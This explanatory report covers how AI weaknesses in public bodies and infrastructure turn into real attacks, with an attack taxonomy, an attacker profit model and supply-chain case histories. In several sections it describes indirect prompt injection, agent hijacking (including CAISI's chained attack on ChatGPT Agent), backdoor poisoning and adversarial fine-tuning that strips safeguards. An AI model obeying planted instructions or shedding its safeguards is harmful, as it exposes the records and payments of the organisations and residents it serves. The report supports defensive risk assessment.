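# How theoretical weaknesses in AI become real attacks on government and critical infrastructure

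## How AI is used in government and infrastructure, and where it can be attacked

Public bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, health, transport and telecoms) use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, summarise case notes, answer questions from the public and forecast demand. These systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software. They also have some of their own, because an AI model's behaviour depends on its training data and the text or measurements it receives in use, as well as on its code. Researchers call the study of attacks that exploit these AI-specific weaknesses adversarial machine learning.

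A council officer might use an AI assistant to answer a resident's emailed complaint about a repair. When the officer asks for a summary and a draft reply, the assistant searches the council's files for the tenancy record and earlier letters. *Hi, how can I help?* (Stein, 2026) reports that Lewisham council in London has rolled out Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, to its staff without a published AI policy. South Dublin County Council lets staff use Copilot for drafting, including replies to elected representatives, and Echo.ie's *SDCC is slammed over use of AI with personal information* quotes its admission that it has "no blanket prohibition" on personal data in approved AI tools. As Microsoft describes it, Copilot connects a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, to the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission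 to open.

One piece of software therefore handles a stranger's text and confidential records in the same task. Suppose the resident's email also contains instructions meant for the assistant. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warns in its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for the country's public bodies, that AI models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the material they process. South Dublin requires an officer to check every output before it goes out. That catches a bad letter but offers less protection if the assistant has already sent data elsewhere.

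### Three kinds of deployment

Office assistants and chatbots like the council's are the most visible kind. The health service in England is giving 505,000 clinicians and support staff access to Copilot for drafting documents and analysing data (NHS England, *500000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*). Delaney's *‘Less admin, more care’* (2026) describes how three Welsh councils, Swansea, Carmarthenshire and Rhondda Cynon Taf, use it for the paperwork around care visits. These tools respond to a person's request, and that person decides what to do next.

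An agent uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input, so it might open a case, change a record and send a payment where an assistant would only have drafted a note. According to Microsoft (2026), the agreement behind the English rollout also includes software that the health service can use to build and deploy its own agents, though having the software does not mean that any agents are in use. NCSC-IE found that a significant number of the Irish public bodies it surveyed were considering agents for the near term, though only twelve people answered the survey. It is concerned about the access agents have, because they often hold elevated credentials and connect a model to live databases and operational tools.

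Predictive models are older and attract less notice. They produce a number or a category, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the likelihood that a pump will fail. They still account for most industrial uses of AI, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In infrastructure, such a model may sit close to operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. NCSC-IE gives two invented examples, a grid operator that uses AI to optimise distribution and a water body that uses it to monitor quality and plan maintenance. These show what could go wrong but don't measure how far real operators have adopted AI. The risk depends largely on whether an engineer reads the model's output or a controller acts on it directly.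 In either case, the surrounding systems are weak. Kate, technical director for security of AI research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Powell in an interview for the professional body BCS that many industrial control systems were designed without security in mind.

### The parts of an AI system and the attacks that enter at each

All three kinds have roughly the same structure. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to known attacks, divides an AI system into a training environment, where developers produce the model, and an operation environment, where the model receives inputs, draws on connected information and returns outputs. The table follows that order, from the training data to the user.

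| Part | What it is | Attack that enters there | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which developers train the model | Data poisoning | The attacker plants or alters examples to change how the model behaves |
| Training data | As above | Backdoor poisoning | The planted examples create hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
| Model file | The stored numbers (parameters, or weights) that training produces | Model poisoning | The attacker changes the parameters directly |
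| Model file | As above | Code injection | The attacker distributes a model file with a malicious program inside |
| Serving software | The programs that load the model, pass requests to it and return its answers | Ordinary software exploit | The attacker uses a coding flaw, as in any other program |
| Serving software | As above | Supply-chain attack | The attacker reaches the victim through a supplier, component or update that the victim trusts |
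| Connected data and tools | Emails, files, web pages, databases and the actions open to the model | Indirect prompt injection | The attacker plants instructions in content that the AI system reads |
| User or sensor | Whatever a person types or an instrument measures | Direct prompt injection | The attacker types instructions that override the intended behaviour |
| User or sensor | As above | Evasion | The attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it |
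| User or sensor | As above | Model extraction | The attacker sends many queries and rebuilds the model from its answers |
| User or sensor | As above | Membership inference and model inversion | The attacker works out from the answers who or what was in the training data |
| User or sensor | As above | Energy-latency attack | The attacker sends inputs that waste computing power and slow the service |

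Some attacks need more than one point of entry. In backdoor poisoning, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker must influence the training data and later present an input that contains the trigger. Supply-chain attacks can also deliver a poisoned dataset or model file.

Most of these definitions come from two catalogues that sort attacks differently. The NIST taxonomy first separates predictive AI from generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), then groups attacks by what the attacker wants. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who compiled the Japanese catalogue, object that this lists a single technique in several places; model poisoning, for instance, has three identifiers. They sort by technique instead and list eleven types, including two that they find missing from the NIST taxonomy: code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a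 finished model to remove its safeguards or extract its training data. The Japanese catalogue is probably more useful to a public body deciding what to protect, because an attack's technique, unlike its goal, indicates which part of the system is exposed.

Neither catalogue covers the software that serves the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, and Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that ordinary protections are already in place. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), offers a workable test for this division: if the flaw would persist without the AI, it is a software flaw. The division makes sense for researchers, but a public body that treated either catalogue as a complete list of its exposures would miss an important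 one. Kate told Powell that most recent incidents described as AI supply-chain attacks were "very traditional software supply chain compromises", in which attackers relied on enthusiasm for AI and poor security practice rather than any new AI technique.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the harm from an attack by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. It is lost if the council's assistant passes a tenant's record to a stranger, or if a hospital's diagnostic model leaks patient data. (The NIST taxonomy classifies such harm as "privacy".) Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and free from tampering. NCSC-IE describes two hypothetical attacks on integrity. In one, a criminal takes over the agents in a tax system, switches off the fraud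 checks and triggers refunds. In the other, a spy group corrupts water-quality monitoring so that contamination goes unnoticed. Availability means that the service works when people need it. An attacker who floods a benefits chatbot with requests that need a lot of computation can overload its servers and increase the cost of running it.

How much each property matters depends on the service. A water company would lose little if an outsider read its chlorine levels, but a great deal if the readings were false. For a social work department, disclosure alone can cause harm. A single attack can also violate several properties at once, as in the tax scenario, where the criminal steals taxpayers' data along with the money. Kiribuchi and colleagues link prompt injection to leaked internal data, corrupted internal data and compromise of the whole system. They single out system compromise because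 it lets an attacker go on to violate all three properties by conventional means.

### CVE numbers and the KEV catalogue

Two public records help to establish how far a weakness has progressed from theory to real attacks. The first is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each publicly known vulnerability in a specific product its own identifier. For example, CVE-2026-33017 is a flaw in Langflow, a package for building AI applications. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that an authorised body, such as a software vendor, an open-source project or a research group, assigns the number. The published record must contain a description and at least one public reference. A CVE number is good evidence that a flaw exists, but it does not show that anyone has used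 the flaw in an attack.

CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It adds a vulnerability when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has actively exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Scanning for the flaw, security research and publishing proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack is possible, do not count as exploitation. Failed attempts do count, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to attract intruders. An entry therefore means that attackers have used the flaw, but not necessarily that they harmed any organisation. It also may not reveal the target. SecurityWeek found some entries for which no public report of an attack seemed to exist, although CISA confirmed to the outlet that attackers had exploited every one.

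Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, four factors determine how fast US federal agencies must fix a flaw: whether it is in the KEV catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

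Neither record is fully suited to AI. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, so the general inability of language models to separate instructions from data has no number and no patch, and it can enter the KEV catalogue only through individual products. CISA also defines active exploitation as the execution of malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, which is a poor description of a plain-English email that steers an assistant into disclosing a file. If a type of AI attack is missing from the catalogue, that is weak evidence that attackers have not used it.

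### Five stages from theory to attack

A scale of five stages, each with its own test, keeps the evidence in order.

1. Described: someone has published an account of how the attack would work. The test is a stated mechanism, which nobody need have tried.
2. Demonstrated: researchers have made the attack work under conditions they controlled. The test is a reported result against an actual model or a test system.
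3. Found in a product: someone has shown that a named product, in a version that customers use, has the weakness. An acknowledgement from the vendor, a fix or a CVE number usually settles the matter.
4. Exploited in the wild: an attacker has used the weakness against a real victim. The test is reliable evidence of an incident, such as a victim's statement or an investigator's findings. A KEV entry is strong support but can rest on failed attempts.
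5. Exploited at scale: attackers have used the same weakness against many victims by a method they can cheaply repeat. No fixed number marks the threshold; what matters is how little extra work each new victim takes.

The stage applies to a specific weakness in a specific setting. Prompt injection in general can be well past the demonstration stage even if nobody has tried it on a given council's chatbot. Not every weakness goes through the stages in order, because attackers sometimes find a flaw before researchers do.

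Demonstrated attacks vary in how much they prove, and a reported success rate means little unless the reader knows whether the attack was white-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the researcher has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a strong assumption that is useful for testing the worst case. A black-box attack assumes little or no inside knowledge and uses the same interface as an ordinary user, which makes it the more practical threat.

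People confuse the middle three stages partly because the terms are easy to misread. An "exploit" is a working method that may never have been used outside a laboratory, while "exploited" means that somebody has used one in a real attack. "Real-world" is just as ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues write that altered images have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limits, but these were researchers' experiments, some with physical objects, and no attacker was involved.

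Official collections of cases add to the confusion. DSIT presents 23 case studies that mix real attacks with proofs of concept, and concedes that suitable real cases were scarce. NCSC-IE uses the label "case study" for both EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers discovered in Copilot, and the theft of data from companies that ran Ray, an open-source AI framework. On that evidence, EchoLeak belongs at the third stage and Ray at the fourth. NCSC-IE also applies the label to the American property company Zillow, which lost about $300 million on homes that its pricing model had overvalued, though no attacker was involved.

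A lack of reported incidents does not prove that AI systems are safe. NCSC-IE found that few of the Irish public bodies it consulted had any monitoring specific to AI, and an organisation without it could miss an attack of this kind and so never report it.

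## What turns a known weakness into a working attack

Most weaknesses never reach the last of the five stages. Researchers can take a weakness through the first three by themselves, but the last two depend on attackers, who must expect to gain enough from real victims to justify the work.

A weakness needs more than working exploit code to become an attack. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, found exploit code for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers, although some of that code was AI-generated and did not work. In 2025, the company added only about 420 vulnerabilities with that year's numbers to its list of those that attackers had used. Exploit code therefore existed for roughly 25 times as many of the year's vulnerabilities as attackers were known to have used.

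### The attacker's profit

An attacker who tries one method on many targets can expect a profit of

N(pV − c) − F

where N is the number of targets, p is the chance that an attempt on one target succeeds, V is the value of a success, c is the cost of each attempt and F is the one-off cost of building the attack.

A criminal might plant instructions in emails so that AI assistants leak payment details. In this invented example, building and testing the attack costs £50,000, each attempt costs £1, one attempt in 200 succeeds, and each success brings in £2,000. The average attempt then earns £2,000 ÷ 200 = £10, or £9 after its cost, so the criminal needs 5,556 targets to recover the £50,000. If the criminal can buy a ready-made kit for £5,000 instead, 556 targets are enough.

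The other terms matter too, though not equally:

| Change from the starting figures | Average gain per target | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | £9 | 5,556 |
| F falls to £5,000 | £9 | 556 |
| V rises to £20,000 | £99 | 506 |
| p rises to 1% | £19 | 2,632 |
| c falls to 10p | £9.90 | 5,051 |
| p falls to 0.05% | £0 | No number is enough |

Defenders should aim for the last row. Once pV drops to c or below, the attacker gains nothing from extra targets, however many there are.

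Adoption of AI raises N. If 3,000 organisations use the vulnerable assistant, at the starting figures the criminal would earn £27,000 from them but lose £23,000 overall, so the attack isn't worth building. If 10,000 organisations use it, the same attack would make a £40,000 profit.

Agent privileges raise V, because an attacker gains much more from an agent that can make payments than from an assistant that can only draft text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, advises developers to judge the possible harm as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. Privileges can also raise p, because when an agent acts alone, there is no officer who might notice something odd.

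Shared attack tools lower F, since one person does the work and others copy it. Without them, F is mostly skilled labour. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a RAND Corporation study that found developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. At an assumed £1,000 a day, that is £22,000. Publishing a patch also cuts the cost, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may now be using language models for this kind of analysis.

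Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's expect small and mid-sized companies to become more viable targets as AI reduces the cost and effort of an attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). The same presumably applies to small councils and rural water companies, which may have escaped attackers' attention until now because attacking them was not worth the effort.

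The four factors in CISA's June 2026 directive closely match these terms, although the agency does not use the formula. Public exposure determines whether a system counts towards N, automation lowers c, and the degree of control affects V. Known exploitation means that someone has already incurred F. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

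### Where the model fails

The formula suits criminals who want money and have many possible victims. An intelligence service may instead want documents, or access to a power network that it could use in a crisis. Neither has a market price, and a state may pay the full cost of building an attack to reach a single target. An electricity operator therefore isn't necessarily safe just because few companies run the same equipment.

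In investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). One malicious program, Brickstorm, stayed on network devices for almost 400 days. A criminal who needed to recover costs quickly would have little reason to wait so long.

The formula also treats p and N as fixed, but both fall slowly as organisations install updates. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and 107 days to patch others. Half of the original targets are therefore still available nearly three months after disclosure.

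A positive result also does not mean that anyone will attack, because criminals have other ways to make money, and some carry less risk of arrest. Someone who could make £40,000 with a few telephone calls has little reason to use an exploit that would make the same amount.

### SQL injection, MD5 and Spectre

Many websites use what visitors type into a form to build commands in SQL, the language programs use to work with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command instead of a name or an order number, and the database runs it. A single form field can let the attacker copy or alter everything in the database.

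Hackers were describing the technique publicly by the late 1990s, but David C dates the peak of the attacks to about 2010. By then SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had protected themselves. The technique had changed little, but N had grown enormously. A decade of breaches then led developers to adopt safer defaults. The main remedy, the parameterised query, sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This reduced p to almost nothing wherever developers used it, and the attack is now rare on websites. The same remedy is not available for prompt injection because LLMs have no comparable separation between instructions and data.

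MD5 is a hash function, a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. It is secure only if nobody can produce two files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published such pairs, known as collisions. The files were meaningless, and it was not obvious how an attacker could use them. In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues got a commercial certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, to sign a harmless certificate with the same fingerprint as one they had forged. They could have used the forgery to impersonate almost any secure website.

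The first known malicious use of an MD5 collision came to light in 2012, when investigators analysed Flame, espionage malware found mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had used the collision to forge a Microsoft signature so that the malware would pass as a Windows update. The discovery came eight years after the first collisions and four years after a public demonstration that should have ended reliance on MD5. Flame's makers needed expert mathematicians and had few targets, so the profit model would have predicted no attack. Investigators attributed it to a state. Criminals who wanted their software to look trustworthy had cheaper options, such as stealing a signing key.

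Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, had far more potential targets because it affected nearly every modern processor. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. A malicious program can induce wrong guesses and then work out secrets from the traces they leave in the processor's memory cache. Yet few real attacks are known to have used Spectre. The attacker must already be running code on the victim's machine and must adapt the method to the processor, and the method extracts data slowly. Someone with that much access can usually steal a password file by ordinary means. Spectre leaves little evidence, so some use may have gone unnoticed, but the difficulty of using it is enough to explain its absence from ordinary crime.

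### How many flaws attackers use

The broadest count comes from the data behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates how likely attackers are to use each CVE-numbered vulnerability in the next 30 days. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, produced with FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, covered 237,687 published vulnerabilities and found exploitation activity for about 6% of them. Tenable gives the number exploited as 13,807 in July 2024. More recent figures suggest little change. Empirical Security, the company behind the current version of EPSS, puts the number of published vulnerabilities above 318,000 in *EPSS V5 Is Here* and reports exploitation of more than 18,000 in *Empirical Foundation*, which is again a little under 6%.

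Very few of these attacks spread widely. Half of the exploited vulnerabilities never showed up in more than one in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. Together, the Cyentia figures imply that at most about three in every thousand published vulnerabilities have reached more than one in ten organisations.

Other counts give much lower rates, mainly because they measure something narrower. CISA's KEV catalogue covers only flaws that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 it held 1,228 vulnerabilities, which *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) puts at about 0.5% of all those with CVE numbers. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026, but attackers had had at most eight months to use them.

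The chance that attackers will use any given flaw appears to be falling, even as the number of exploited flaws rises. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, using VulnCheck's list, which is broader than CISA's. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45%, partly because AI tools now find so many. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Evidence of exploitation often takes months to emerge, so the latest ratio could still rise.

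Google's count shows a steeper increase, from an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. The researchers caution that the totals are so small that a single campaign or a large batch of vendor disclosures can shift the monthly figure (ITPro, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, 2026).

CVE numbers cover only flaws in particular products, so none of these percentages applies to prompt injection or data poisoning as techniques. The AI products in the data are mostly software around the model. Garrity found 28 exploited vulnerabilities in these products, including flaws in gateways and tools for building agents.

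### How soon they use them

Mandiant's average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 is −7 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out. A few attacks that started many months early can pull the average below zero even if most began after the patch.

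VulnCheck's median delay between the publication of a CVE record and the first attack, which extreme cases affect less than they would a mean, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The quickest attacks did not become more common, though. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 23.6% of exploited flaws by the day of publication in 2024 and 28.96% in 2025. The share was 23.43% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, attackers exploited around 200 new vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025.

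Some estimates are far shorter. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports on data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. The gap between a week and 80 days probably reflects which flaws each company counts more than any sudden change over the summer. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting for the first time. Based on the figures in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), about 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year.

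A public body therefore faces two different deadlines. Attackers may arrive within days when a flaw is easy to reach and gives them a lot of control. One group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software within four days of disclosure in 2026, and five more groups followed within a week. Attackers reached a flaw in Langflow, the AI application builder, in about 20 hours. Old flaws also stay useful to attackers. In the Cyentia data, 38% of current exploitation attempts were aimed at vulnerabilities more than ten years old, for which F fell to almost zero long ago.

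### Why attackers prefer simpler routes

Much research on attacking AI assumes an attacker with mathematical skill and patience. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output. An attacker can use it to find a tiny alteration that makes a malicious file look harmless. Calculating the gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals; without that, the attacker has to estimate it from many queries.

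Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no case in which anyone had used gradients or adversarial examples, which are carefully altered inputs. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades and still worked.

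Real systems also present attackers with obstacles that laboratory tests leave out. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers, each combining machine learning with other checks. The first layers blocked the mass querying that many published attacks need. The final decision drew on all the layers and came after a delay, so an attacker could not easily infer the model's output. Researchers rarely measure the money or effort needed to overcome such obstacles. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. Most attack papers counted queries instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.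 Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed the most successful evasions, which the detector would have classified as safe with high confidence. The Incident Database has a similar gap because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The group ends its presentation of the work by admitting that it cannot yet prove the claim in the title.

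Later work mostly agrees, though some of it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, cites them when it says there is still no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade one. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, also rely on them when they judge that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, provides independent support. It found that all six of the most studied attacks could apply to AI as companies use it, but that researchers often gave the attacker information that would rarely be available in practice.

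Mandiant's cases also fit the argument. In 2025, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions and through voice phishing, in which they phone someone and talk them into giving access, in 11%. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

This argument is about effort, and some attacks on AI take little of it, so it shouldn't reassure us about AI in general. Prompt injection needs no gradients and no access to the model's internals, only text that the model will read. If attackers do choose the simplest route, we should expect them to use prompt injection long before adversarial examples.

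### The test of ChatGPT Agent

A government test in 2025 showed how a simple technique can make other flaws usable in an attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates software for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration.

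CAISI's team found two previously unknown traditional software vulnerabilities. The team at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection in which planted content redirects an agent from its task. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The weakness belongs at the third stage because CAISI found it in a released product, OpenAI fixed it, and there is no report of a real victim.

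This test mostly supports Apruzzese and colleagues, who had urged researchers to study whole systems instead of isolated models. The successful attack depended on the whole system. It combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking, and the account of it doesn't mention gradients. But the attack wasn't simple, because CAISI needed specialists in both cybersecurity and AI. An attacker without them would have faced a high F. That barrier may not last, since the team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

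The result also shows that estimates of p can mislead. Each software flaw seemed to have almost no chance of success on its own, so a public body that assessed them one at a time could reasonably have put both at the bottom of its list. Success rates also depend on how hard the tester tries. NIST reports that in another set of hijacking tests, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks well, but the success rate rose sharply once testers wrote new attacks for that model.

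A 50% success rate in a test overstates p in the profit model, however, because outside a test the victim's agent must first come across the planted content. If half of all attempts on real targets succeeded, the criminal in the earlier example would break even after 51 attempts. But if only one agent in a hundred came across the content, p would be back to 0.5% and the criminal would again need 5,556 targets.

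OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. It could do so because it runs the service itself. Customers had no update to install, so the number of possible targets (N) fell to zero at once. A public body that hosts its own AI software has to find, test and install each fix, and its systems remain possible targets until it does.

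## What attacks on ordinary software supply chains show

A public body that installs every fix promptly still has to trust whoever supplies the fixes, and supply-chain attacks exploit that trust. Computer scientists described the danger decades before spies and criminals made much use of it. The cases since then give some idea of what to expect as public bodies buy AI.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a computer runs. A buyer can't rule out hidden functions just by reading the source code, as Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained when he accepted the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) dates the lecture to October 1983, and the lecture appeared in print in August 1984.

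Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this. But compilers are often written in the language they translate, so programmers use the old version to build the new one. Thompson made a second alteration so that, whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source, and every later version would still contain them, with "no trace in source anywhere".

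The trick relies on a compiler's normal ability to pass on information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson's example was the symbol \v, which stands for character number 11. A programmer has to give the compiler that number once. After that, the source code can simply define \v as \v, because the existing binary already contains the number and passes it on to the next. Thompson called the first step training the compiler, and thought it was as close to a learning program as he had seen.

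Ken Thompson took the idea of a compiler backdoor from an Air Force critique of an earlier operating system, so he moved it from "described" to "demonstrated" on the five-stage scale, but he reported no victim. He concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, but no council or water company could write all its own code. David A. Wheeler published a more practical check in 2005. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the outcome with the suspect compiler's binary. A match means the binary corresponds to its source, unless the independent compiler has the same backdoor.

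Most later attackers did not need anything so ingenious, because few customers inspect what a supplier sends them.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and demanding $300 in bitcoin to restore each one. It arrived through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to deal with the Ukrainian tax system. About 80% of the country's businesses had the program, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, a report by Cisco's security research group Talos, which investigated with the vendor's cooperation.

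The intruders had stolen an administrator's login at the vendor. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) traces a backdoor to at least three official M.E.Doc updates, released in April, May and June. The hidden code collected the official registration number of every company whose accounts were on the machine. It sent these numbers to M.E.Doc's update server during routine checks for new versions, so the traffic looked normal. The numbers would have let the attackers pick out individual organisations, but on 27 June they apparently attacked everyone they could reach. They reconfigured the update server to relay requests to a machine of their own, and restored the original settings a little over three hours later. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that window.

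Inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* explains that its most effective method was usually to steal Windows passwords from one computer and use ordinary administration tools to log in to others. The malware also exploited flaws in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed 105 days before the attack. Installing that fix did not protect a computer if the malware had captured a password that worked on it.

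Ukrainian police confirmed that the malware had affected more than 2,000 companies in the country. It also reached government computers in several other countries and cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), although ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost the computer systems it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The charges against the six indicted military intelligence officers remain accusations, but the British and American governments had already blamed the Russian military.

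Heritage Valley and two companies named in the indictment together lost nearly $1 billion. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* put the total damage at billions of dollars, and the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* puts it at $10 billion. Much of the loss fell on organisations the malware never infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that disruption passed from the infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most.

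The ransom demand was a disguise. CISA found no link between the encryption key and the identification number that victims were told to send with their payment, so the attackers probably could not have restored the files. The attack was obvious once it began, but by then the backdoor had gone undetected for ten weeks.

Victims' computers regularly checked the vendor's server for updates, and NotPetya's makers controlled what it sent back, so they did not have to trick anyone into opening an attachment. This is not a reason for organisations to stop updating. On 18 May the attackers had used the same backdoor to send out different ransomware, with little success. ESET attributes this to a clean update that M.E.Doc had released the day before, which removed the backdoor from most machines. If so, updating promptly protected companies in May, although it exposed them to NotPetya in June.

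### SolarWinds

Many US federal agencies used Orion, software from the Texas company SolarWinds that monitors and manages the devices on an organisation's network. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, dates the first intrusion at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They first inserted test code into Orion, presumably to see whether anyone would notice. In February 2020 they put a backdoor into a file that SolarWinds unknowingly included in several updates between late March and early June.

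After a customer installed the update, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the network and sent it to the attackers, who decided whether to go further. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100.

Nine federal agencies were among them. The Week's *NASA, FAA reportedly among 9 federal agencies targeted in alleged Russian cyberattack* lists the departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The *Washington Post* identified the other two as NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, neither of which confirmed or denied the report. At the Justice Department, the intruders got into the email accounts of about 3% of employees, according to the compliance news service PubKGroup.

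FireEye, a private security company that the attackers had also broken into, found evidence of the campaign in November 2020 and made it public in December. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity adviser, said US intelligence agencies had missed it largely because they could not see into private networks and because the attackers had launched it from within the United States (reported by SecurityWeek).

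In the profit formula, an extra target costs little, but for a spy, each new intrusion risks discovery and the loss of access to all the other targets. It made sense to be selective, and GAO describes the chosen customers as having high intelligence value. The choice was not due to technical limits. GAO concluded that the attackers could have used the same access for far more destructive operations, which is roughly what happened in Ukraine.

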